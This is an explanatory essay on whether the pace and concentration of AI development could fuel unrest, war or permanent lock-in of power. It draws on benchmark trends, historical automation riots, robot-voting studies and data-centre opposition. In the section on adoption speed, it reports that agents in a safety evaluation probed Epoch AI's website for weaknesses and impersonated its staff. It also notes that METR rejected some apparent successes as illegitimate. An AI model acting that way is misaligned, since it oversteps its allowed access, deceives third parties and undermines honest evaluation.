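# How the speed and concentration of AI development may bear on political instability and existential risk

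## The argument, its terms and the state of AI development

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since 2023, and a handful of companies build the most capable systems. Many researchers and some of those companies' leaders worry about this combination. They argue that rapid change could set off unrest or war, which could end in a disaster from which humanity never recovers, and that a few people in control of the best AI could take power permanently. The argument draws on political science, economics and the study of existential risk, a field that philosophers at Oxford did much to found. It contains several separate causal claims, although people often present it as a single story, and one claim can be false even if the others are true.

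### The terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. The definition includes a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, but not a plague that killed most people if the survivors rebuilt. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe, over a stated period or over all time. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Australian philosopher Toby Ord put the risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6 overall, and at 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with ours. These are his considered judgements, and nobody can check them against a record. Catastrophic risk is a looser term with a lower threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) counts several million deaths, or severe disruption of the world's political order, as enough.

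Ord also introduced the idea of a risk factor, a condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one. The standard example is great-power war, which might not kill everyone but could wreck cooperation on other dangers and push states towards weapons they would otherwise avoid. Formally, a condition F is a risk factor for a catastrophe X when P(X | F) is greater than P(X | not F), other things being equal. The size of the difference also matters, and an argument with two steps has to multiply the effects of each. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that fast AI progress raised the chance of a major political breakdown by 10 percentage points, and that a breakdown raised the chance of existential catastrophe by 1 point. The route through breakdown would then add only 0.1 percentage points to the chance of existential catastrophe.

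Political instability means riots, political violence, coups, the breakdown of government, or war. It does not include a ruling party losing power in an election. Pace means how fast AI capabilities improve, for instance the yearly rise in the best score on a standard test. Some writers instead use it to mean how fast people and firms adopt AI, which can be very different. Concentration means how few firms, states or people control the most capable AI and what it yields. Concentration would be extreme if one company owned the only data centre able to train a leading model.

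### Five links

Allan Dafoe, in *AI Governance*, an overview chapter for an Oxford handbook, sets out clusters of extreme risk that range from inequality and authoritarianism to great-power war. Rearranged by cause and effect, worries of this kind come down to five links:

1. From pace to instability. AI takes jobs, wealth and status from some groups faster than institutions can adjust, and the losers riot, revolt or turn to extremists. Chin gives mass unemployment as the first effect and political breakdown as the second.
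2. From instability to catastrophe. A state in collapse or at war loses its grip on dangerous technology, or takes risks that a calmer government would refuse.
3. From pace to catastrophe directly. Developers in a race cut corners on safety and lose control of a system. No riot or coup need happen first.
4. From concentration to war. A state expects a rival to gain an overwhelming lead in AI and attacks while it still can.
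5. From concentration to lock-in. A small group uses its control of AI to take power, or to keep it, in a way that nobody can later reverse.

Dafoe asks readers to treat his theoretical claims as hypotheses, and the history he cites supports that caution. Earlier broadly used technologies, such as steam and electricity, also shifted power and wealth, and people who expected to lose by them resisted. The results of that resistance ranged from minor regulatory protections to revolutions, so the history gives little basis for predicting where in that range AI would fall.

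Political stability is also a poor measure of safety. A tyranny that lasted forever would be the most stable government in history and an existential catastrophe. Dafoe writes that constant surveillance, social manipulation, better lie detection and autonomous weapons could sustain one. An uprising that overthrew such a regime in its early years would count as political instability, yet it would make the world safer. Remedies can reduce one risk while increasing another. Putting AI into fewer hands might ease a race between developers but make it easier to seize power. Spreading it widely is risky too, because Dafoe thinks unchecked military and economic competition could lead to lock-in by pulling the future towards whatever competes best, whether or not it is good for anyone.

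### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would take on tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. It then runs each model about six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, in effect p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, p is one half.

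That horizon rose from two seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, according to Globaia, a group that turns AI data into charts. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks used for that series. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and added that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models can do tasks of about a working week and that the doubling time is now 3.6 months. This second-hand figure, about 110 days, is within the earlier interval, so it would not prove that the trend has sped up even if it is right.

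METR acknowledges several limits to its time horizon figure, which measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI can run unattended. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and can be scored automatically, unlike the work in most jobs. The professionals start each task without prior context, so an eight-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new hire than for someone who knows the project. Even among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes as illegitimate, according to Metavert.

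In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that these gaps invalidate the forecasts built on the chart. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google on how staff use AI, where models manage much shorter tasks. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart imply. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, partly supports him. She tried six models on real tasks from her research institute, Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Both objections concern how much useful work a model with a given horizon can do, and neither shows that progress has stopped.

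The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by Epoch AI, combines dozens of tests into one score per model. Epoch sets its arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that feature gained about 6 points a year. In Globaia's November 2026 copy of the data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the top score, 174. That score isn't directly comparable with those in earlier editions, because Epoch changed its statistical method on 4 November, according to its *Our latest work*. GPT-4, for example, has 126 points in the September edition and 122 in the November copy.

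A more worrying sign comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR spent about 11 weeks with the company's internal data and staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scores on the company's own version of the index had grown at 1.9 times their previous rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR ruled out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to make a model) as the cause. According to Globaia's summary, METR's rough guess is that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

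If AI is speeding up AI development, everyone who has to adapt has less time to do so than the past trend suggests. But the evidence is thin in places. Adding other companies' models to the comparison cuts the acceleration from 1.9 to 1.4 times. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of METR's assessment. Employees with the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, which is hard to reconcile with the company moving only twice as fast. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that AI is speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

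### How fast society takes it up

Change is slower outside the laboratories. The share of US firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that rate, the share would not reach half until about 2031, and a firm that answers yes may use AI very little. Globaia cites Stanford University's finding that deployment of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions on their own, is still in single-digit percentages across most business functions.

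*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates the invention of a method, the development of products that use it and the adoption of those products, each of which moves at its own speed. Adoption is slow because people have to retrain, firms have to reorganise and regulators have to be satisfied, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The essay compares AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned the factory floor around electric power. On this view, a sudden jump in AI test scores does not produce a sudden jump in unemployment, and societies have time to respond.

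This is a strong objection to the link from pace to instability, but it is much weaker against the other routes, because some dangers don't require broad adoption. An AI company can use its newest model in its own research at once, without having to persuade customers, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic has done so. An army or a security service could also adopt AI early. Agents can even cause trouble for organisations that never chose to use them. Epoch AI reports that in October 2026 agents in another organisation's safety evaluation probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that ordinary defences, such as better security, can contain such harms. The main disagreement is over whether those defences can keep up.

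### How concentrated development is

Spending and computing capacity suggest that AI development is concentrated in a few organisations. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, against $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, which few organisations can match. Computing capacity also appears to be concentrated geographically. Epoch estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares two sites rather than two countries, but it suggests that China is far behind.

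The race for the top score looks more open by Globaia's count of 12 changes of leader between companies since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Epoch's September table shows less turnover. Every record in it belongs to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and OpenAI held the lead for all but 39 days from September 2024 to June 2026. The runners-up in the table were close, though. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, a gap of less than two months at the usual rate of progress, and Anthropic's model was ahead on software engineering.

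Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the best evidence against concentration. Chinese companies made all four in the table below. Each model's lag is the time since any model first matched its score, calculated from Epoch AI's September data.

| Open-weight model | Released | Score | First model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
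| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

A lead of four to seven months suggests that no single firm or state is about to leave everyone else behind, but that figure could be misleading for two reasons. The index covers only models that companies have released, and METR found several at Anthropic that the public had never seen. A lag in months also means more when progress is faster, because at double the pace, four months brings as much progress as eight did before.

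### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Nobody has observed AI destroying a state, so the case for each link rests on four kinds of indirect evidence. A natural experiment is a historical accident that exposes some places to a cause but not other, similar places. It can show that the cause had an effect, and how large, but only for that cause in that setting. Researchers can measure how a new machine affected farm labourers, for example, but must still argue that office workers facing AI would behave the same way. A formal model derives conclusions from assumptions. It can prove that a race between developers would make them careless under certain conditions, and show which condition matters most, but not that the conditions hold. Scenarios are weaker evidence of probability than either, because each added detail makes the whole less likely, but a good one shows that a chain of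 events is coherent and identifies signs to look for along the way. An expert survey records what informed people believe and how much they disagree, but those beliefs can change quickly. The AI Futures Project forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* are a small panel, not a survey, but their views changed within months. In August 2026, as Globaia recounts, even the most bullish of them gave less than a 4% chance to the pace that METR's report implied three months later. By November, all six expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

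## Automation and unrest before AI: threshing machines and robots

Two research teams have tested whether labour-saving machines cause unrest. One studied threshing machines in England around 1830 and found that they led farm workers to set fires and smash machines. The other studied industrial robots in western Europe since the 1990s and found that they moved voters towards radical-right parties.

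### Threshing and winter work

Threshing loosens harvested grain from its husks. Before machines, labourers did it by hand with a jointed stick called a flail. The work was slow and done in winter, when farms had little other work. According to *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020), threshing provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. A landowner from Canterbury said that in his parish, which had no machines, threshing in 23 barns kept at least fifteen men employed until May.

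Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, and they spread quickly only after 1810. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold and a water-driven one tenfold, and women and boys could operate them. The effect on jobs shows up in unemployment figures from 1834. The economists' earlier working paper, Voth and Caprettini's *Rage against the Machines* (2017), which they revised in 2019, put unemployment 5.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer on average, and the gap was 2.1 points wider where machines had spread. Machines made no difference to summer unemployment. (The published article presents 5.5% and 7.6% as winter unemployment rates, but the average winter rate in its own data is 12.8%, so the figures only make sense as the gap between seasons.)

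The riots began in August 1830 in Kent. More than 3,000 incidents, including arson, looting and attacks on officials, followed across 45 counties. Farmers received threatening letters from a mythical "Captain Swing". Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines before the end of the year. They also demanded higher wages, and in many parishes they drove out the overseers who ran poor relief.

Machines were only one grievance. The harvest had been poor, news of revolutions in France and Belgium had arrived, and Irish migrants were competing for work. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compared the riots to a wildfire and said the question is why the forest was dry, since someone will always throw a match.

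### Counting machines and riots

Caprettini and Voth located threshing machines by searching 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from January 1800 to July 1830 for the phrase "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes. Some offered a farm for sale or lease with its machine, and others came from manufacturers who listed their customers. The economists added machines recorded in a series of official farming surveys. Their riot data came from a historical society's database of court records and newspaper reports. Of the 9,674 parishes in their sample, about 5% had a recorded machine and 14% had at least one riot.

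The probability of a riot was 13.6% in parishes without a threshing machine and 26.1% in parishes with one. After adjustment for population density, the share of farm workers, distance from the first riot and other differences, each extra machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish. The working paper also found more unrest of other kinds where there were more machines, so rioters' need for machines to smash does not fully explain the link.

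This correlation can still mislead. Farmers who feared trouble may have avoided the machines, which would hide part of the effect. An unmeasured factor, such as harsh landlords, may have led to both machines and riots. Most of the machines also never appeared in the advertisements. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements.

### Heavy soil as an instrument

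If a lottery had decided which parishes got machines, comparing winners with losers would show the machines' effect. An instrumental variable is a substitute for the lottery that changes how much of the suspected cause a place gets but affects the outcome in no other way. Caprettini and Voth used the share of a parish's land with heavy, clay-rich soil. Wheat was hard to grow on England's clay, and it was the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit. Parishes with heavy soil therefore had less use for the machines, however angry or content their labourers were. If these parishes also had fewer riots, and soil affected riots only through the machines, then the machines caused riots.

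The size of the effect is a ratio:

effect of one machine = (effect of soil on riots) / (effect of soil on machines) = (−0.218) / (−0.034) ≈ 6.4

A parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than an otherwise similar parish with no heavy soil, or about 6.4 riots per machine. Controlling for differences between regions raises the estimate to 6.6.

The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is too high to take literally. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, so 6.4 riots each would mean 0.40 riots per parish, more than actually took place. But the 95% interval runs from roughly 3.2 to 9.5, and at the low end machines would account for about two-thirds of the riots. The estimate is also inflated because many machines went unrecorded. If newspapers reported only one in nine everywhere, each real machine caused about 0.7 riots. The working paper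 suggests the figure is also high because the soil measure singles out big wheat-growing parishes, which employed many people in summer and had the most winter work to lose. The evidence that machines caused riots is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how many riots they caused.

A valid instrument must strongly affect the suspected cause. Soil does so here, with an F-statistic (the usual measure of an instrument's strength) of 17.7, or 15.9 after controlling for regional differences; researchers commonly want at least 10. The instrument must also affect the outcome only through the suspected cause, which nobody can prove. Caprettini and Voth looked for signs of another route and found none. Heavy soil was unrelated to population density, the mix of occupations, spending on poor relief or the share of land under cereals. It also did not predict earlier unrest, which they measured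 using newspaper reports of 610 cases of arson and 69 attacks on machines between 1758 and 1829.

Some doubt remains about 1830 itself, because a poor harvest that year could have hit wheat country hardest with or without machines, and a check on earlier decades would not reveal this. Voth and Caprettini calculated that soil's direct effect on riots would need to make up at least 74% of its total effect before the result stopped being statistically significant. This supports the finding that machines had some effect, although a smaller direct effect of soil would still reduce the estimate.

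### Other work, common land and poor relief

The effect of machines on rioting was smaller where workers had somewhere else to go. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes in half by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. In the nearer half, the effect of a machine was a third as large as in the farther half. They explain this with the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" and "voice". People who can leave a bad situation have less reason to protest about it.

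Enclosure, which turned common land into private farmland, had the opposite effect. The link between machines and riots was strong where landowners had enclosed more land and markedly weaker elsewhere. Many labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep on the commons, and losing that land left them almost entirely dependent on wages. Both comparisons use ordinary correlations, because the soil instrument is too weak within smaller groups of parishes. Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive, and parishes near industrial towns may have been calmer for other reasons.

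The case for welfare is less direct. Under England's Poor Laws, each parish supported its own poor residents but owed nothing to outsiders. This relief gave labourers some income in winter but discouraged them from moving to find work. Voth told the American Economic Association that good welfare systems let a society accept new machines without making some people lose too much. This is plausible, but the Swing data don't test it. The figures on relief spending cover only 1,251 parishes, and Caprettini and Voth lacked the data to adjust for discontent with the Poor Laws. The attacks on overseers suggest that a badly run system could itself provoke unrest.

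### How the riots ended, and what followed

The government sent in the army and local militias, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Many farmers also agreed to a minimum wage, and the working paper attributes much of the return of calm to the revival of farm work in the spring. Most of the riots were over by April 1831. The Duke of Wellington's government fell at the peak of the riots, and in 1832 Parliament passed the Great Reform Act, which extended the vote. Voth and Caprettini cite research that attributes the Act's passage partly to the riots.

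The working paper also reports that between 1832 and 1853, a parish at the average distance from a riot adopted 42% more labour-saving machines than a parish that had a riot. The more distant parish also had a third more inventors with patents in the ten years after the riots. If the riots caused these differences, unrest slowed the kind of technological change that had caused it.

Caprettini and Voth left this result out of the published article, and it deserves less confidence than the rest. They controlled for earlier adoption and invention, but they had no instrument for where riots took place. They also counted later machines from newspaper advertisements, so they might have missed machines that farmers bought but didn't want publicised after seeing a neighbour's barn burn.

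### Robots and votes in Europe

Industrial robots have spread gradually. Bachmann, Gonschor and colleagues (2022) found that the number per 1,000 workers quadrupled in Europe between 2000 and 2017, and doubled in Germany, which has the most robots per worker. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) examines how robots affected voters' politics in 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015.

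They couldn't just look at people's current jobs. Their earlier working paper, *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), gives the example of someone who loses a secure factory job to a robot and becomes a janitor in a fast-food restaurant. Judging by the new job, this person appears to face little threat from robots, yet the research is about people like this who lost out to automation. Looking at current jobs would also miss people who never got factory work because robots were already doing it.

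So they estimated what job each person would probably have had before the robots came. The formula is:

exposure = g × Σ pⱼθⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability that a person of the same age, sex, education and region would have worked in occupation j in the early 1990s, and θⱼ is how easily machines could do that occupation's work. Adding up pⱼθⱼ over all occupations gives the person's vulnerability. The term g is the percentage growth in the country's robots over the two years before the election. If the number of robots grew by 20%, a man with a vulnerability of 0.7 would have an exposure of 0.14, and a woman with a vulnerability of 0.3 would have an exposure of 0.06.

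The scores for θⱼ come either from estimates of which jobs computers could take over, based partly on expert opinion, or from a 1997 survey that asked people how new technology would affect the number of jobs. Firms tend to buy robots in good times, when voters may be happier with mainstream parties, and this could hide a political effect. The instrument is therefore robot adoption in other countries, which reflects technical progress that countries share and is unlikely to depend on politics in, say, one Italian region.

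The working paper covers 14 countries and reports the effect in several ways. Each row below shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure, a typical difference between people or regions.

| Measure of exposure | Outcome | Rise in radical-right support |
|---|---|---|
| Region's new robots per worker | Official election results | 1.8 points |
| Region's new robots per worker | Votes reported in surveys | 1.4 points |
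| Individual, from estimates of what computers can do | Votes reported in surveys | 2.8 points |
| Individual, from the 1997 survey | Votes reported in surveys | 1.3 points |

According to Bocconi University, where the three researchers teach, people at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, when its average support was about 5%. Inkstick Media (2022) quotes the published article as also finding an effect of 2.8 points, against a baseline of 4.8%. These are large effects for parties with so few voters.

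People more exposed to automation were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with their government and with democracy. Left-wing parties promise more redistribution, but Inkstick Media reports that the effect on support for the radical left was only a third as strong as on support for the radical right. Anelli and colleagues suggest that voters had stopped believing promises of compensation, especially after the financial crisis, and that the radical right's promise to "take back control" appealed to people who felt that their way of life was disappearing.

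Weaker unions may be another reason, since unions used to connect factory workers with left-wing parties. Stanig told PsyPost that his team was collecting union membership data to test this. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (2025) has since found that membership rates fell in western European regions more exposed to robots. If automation weakens unions, it also makes it harder for workers to bargain over automation.

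### How far to trust the robot results

The instrument addresses the possibility that a country's politics or economy affects how many robots its firms buy, but not the fact that vulnerable people differ from others in many ways. In the working paper's main analysis, Anelli and colleagues compare voters in the same country and election, so g is the same for all of them and their exposure differs only because of age, sex, education and region. Less educated men from industrial areas might favour the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots, and replacing g with robot growth abroad does not rule this out.

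Anelli and colleagues tested this objection by comparing people of similar social class and values, which reduced the estimated effect by about a quarter. The result was almost the same when they used robot adoption figures from North America instead of Europe, and when they left out car workers. The published article also adjusts for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status and exposure to globalisation. These checks make it likely that robots had some effect, but they can't rule out every other difference between a machine operator and a university graduate. As with the riots, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

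### Votes, unrest and speed

Voting for a radical-right party is a legal way to express anger and does not itself amount to political instability. Farm labourers in 1830 generally did not have that option. Such a party could cause instability later, for example by refusing to leave office, but Anelli and colleagues studied only the votes, not what followed. The fall in satisfaction with democracy is a more worrying sign, though states can survive widespread dissatisfaction. Of the two studies, only the one on the Swing riots connects machines to violence.

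Neither study isolates the speed of change. Caprettini and Voth added up the machines recorded over three decades, so a parish that got one in 1805 counts the same as a parish that got one in 1829. They conclude that "rapid, regionally concentrated job losses" can lead to violence, but their regressions don't measure how rapid the losses were.

The robot formula includes speed as g, but g only magnifies the differences between more and less vulnerable people, who might vote differently anyway. Testing whether speed matters would require comparing equally vulnerable people at times of fast and slow adoption, which the main analysis doesn't do. The regional measure comes closer, because it counts the robots that firms added in the two years before each election. But a region full of car factories probably adds many robots in every period, which makes it hard to separate a recent surge from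 a large total.

There is still an indirect reason to think that speed matters. The Swing riots were less severe where other work was close by, and finding other work takes time, so faster automation may cause more unrest. This inference remains untested here.

### What absorbed the shocks

Neither episode came close to destroying a state. In England, soldiers, wage concessions and the spring farming season ended the riots, and industrial towns had already taken in some of the workers who might have joined them. In Europe, new jobs did much to limit the unrest. Anelli and colleagues cite research finding that in Germany, job growth in other sectors, mostly business services, made up for the factory jobs lost to robots, although young people found fewer openings in manufacturing. Robots also spread slowly, with the average region in their working paper gaining only 7.6 per 100,000 workers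 a year. Unemployment benefits and free elections probably helped too, but these studies don't show how much.

Some people may have given up. According to a research summary by IFOW, a British institute that studies the future of work, the radical right draws mainly on voters who fear a fall in status, while those already in hardship become more apathetic. But the Swing rioters were in hardship too, so governments cannot assume that people in hardship will be apathetic.

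AI could put more strain on these buffers than robots did. Caprettini and Voth think threshing machines were so disruptive because they took the main winter income of the largest group of workers in most counties and created no skilled jobs. Later inventions mostly displaced small groups, such as telephone operators, and did so gradually. If AI took over much of a country's office work within a few years, displaced workers might have no unaffected industry nearby to move into. So far, most firms have adopted AI slowly, which counts against this. Direct evidence on how exposure to AI affects votes and violence is much newer.

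AI could also make welfare harder to fund. Colantone is optimistic about robots because the firms that adopt them tend to be successful, so governments can tax those firms to support the people who lose out. That works only if the government that needs the revenue can tax the profits. If most of the gains from AI go to a few American companies, other countries could face unemployment without the tax revenue to support people who lose their jobs.

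## Votes, protests and violence over AI since 2025

Economists still disagree about whether AI has left many young people without jobs, and studies of its political effects rely on survey answers. In the United States, residents have already blocked data centres and voted out officials who approved them, and a few people have allegedly attacked the homes of men connected with AI.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

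The best-known evidence of lost jobs comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by how far a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could do their tasks, and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure compares the two:

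gap = 1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. In July 2025 the gap was 15%.

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of them, which may affect the chance of unrest. The farm workers of 1830 were out of work together in the same villages, whereas graduates who never get an offer are scattered and may not know why they were not hired.

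How people use AI offers some evidence on the cause. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, with no similar pattern where they mostly work with the model.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the employment gap between occupations more and less exposed to AI without claiming that AI caused it. The two groups had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is wider in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree weakens the result most. Young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but the difference falls to 9 points after this adjustment and is then hard to distinguish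 from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs, or AI may have hurt them because it is good at what people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real effect.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

The jobs that AI can do are largely jobs that people can do from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two measures, where 1 would mean that both rank occupations in the same order. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they modelled each measure separately, a large difference (two standard deviations) in exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they put both into one model, the effect of remote work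 remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often couldn't be distinguished from zero.

Their explanation is that junior staff need supervision and learn from the people around them, and both are harder at a distance. The economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026) that junior hiring seems to have started falling about six months before ChatGPT came out.

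But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the gap in the payroll data only fell from 18 points to 15. Brynjolfsson's team counted everyone in a job, while Lambert and Schindler looked at who gets hired. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, and they say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

If AI began to affect employment only recently, the effect should have shown up among the graduates of 2026. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for it in the US government's monthly household survey for June, July and August. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking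 for one as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change this result. Reporter.gr (2026), a Greek news site, reported that the rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3%, higher than a year before but within the normal range.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate work but weaker evidence against a modest effect, because the household survey is too imprecise to track small groups such as young workers in exposed jobs. Also, a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a café counts as employed. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) adds that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, which points to a general slowdown. Early-career hiring has clearly weakened, and AI probably accounts for some of the decline, but less than the 19% gap suggests.

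People's beliefs about AI may matter more politically than the economists' conclusions. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Fortune (2026), 81% of Generation Z, roughly people in their teens and twenties, expected AI to reduce job opportunities. Someone who lost out because of remote work can still blame AI and vote accordingly.

### AI exposure, votes and the value of work

Robots mostly threatened factory workers, but AI can do many office tasks, so it might bring the radical right new supporters. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* tests this with three waves of the European Social Survey in 26 countries. It measures exposure to AI as the overlap between the tasks in each respondent's occupation and what patents describe AI as able to do. People in more exposed occupations were more likely to support radical-right parties. Further analysis suggests this was because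 they blamed migrants for pressures that came from technology and had lost trust in politics.

But interviewers carried out those waves between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT, so few respondents can have lost work to a language model. The result may reflect worry about the future, older kinds of automation, or something else that people in these occupations share. It shows which voters might shift politically if AI started to take their jobs, but it doesn't measure a reaction to AI.

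For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) asked 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India in June and July 2026 what they valued in a job. Of those he could classify, 33% mainly valued the work for its own sake, 26% the pay and benefits, 23% the company of other people and 17% the status. These proportions differed little between rich and poor or between office and manual workers.

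He used the answers to examine an old puzzle about automation, which is why people who lose out to machines turn to the radical right even where welfare is generous. In his model, a worker is willing to give up a job for a guaranteed income of

T* = M + (N_W − N_NW)/α

where M is the worker's pay, N_W is everything else the job provides, N_NW is how much of that the worker would have without the job, and α is the value the worker puts on extra income. If the job provides nothing but money, replacing the pay is enough. If it also gives someone a purpose, a payment equal to the lost wage leaves that person worse off. One worker in five told Jacobs they would stay in their job even if offered 120% of their pay to leave.

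The political answers only partly followed this division. People who worked mainly for the money were the most pessimistic about AI's political impact and the most eager to dismantle existing institutions. But among people who expected AI to harm their own industry, pessimism about politics and the belief that the system is "rigged" rose most for those who valued work for other reasons. A basic income might calm the first group and do much less for the second.

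Jacobs measured attitudes, not votes, and pessimistic people may simply expect the worst from both AI and politics. Workers who valued status also asked for the least money to quit, typically 60% of their pay, because many planned to start a business or look for another job. That fits poorly with the theory that losing status drives people to the radical right, although choosing to leave a job is very different from losing it. Google DeepMind, with which Jacobs is affiliated, supported the survey.

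### Opposition to data centres

The largest organised reaction to AI so far is local opposition to data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. They use a great deal of electricity and often water. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, tracks projects that this opposition has blocked or delayed. The table gives its own counts, from *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, *Q2 2025 Update* (2025) and *Q1 2026* (2026).

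| Period | Value of projects blocked or delayed | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|
| Two years to early 2025 | $64 billion | 142 in 24 states |
| April to June 2025 | $98 billion | no count given |
| January to March 2026 | about $130 billion | 833 in 49 states |

These totals vary widely from quarter to quarter, so they are weak evidence of runaway growth. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's total for all of 2025 as $156 billion, which leaves only $58 billion for the other three quarters of that year combined. A few very large projects can determine a quarter's total. The totals also combine projects that opponents stopped with projects that may still go ahead. In the earliest count, blocked projects made up only $18 billion of the $64 billion. The number of groups is probably a better measure of how far the movement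 has spread, and Data Center Watch (2026) found that it more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026.

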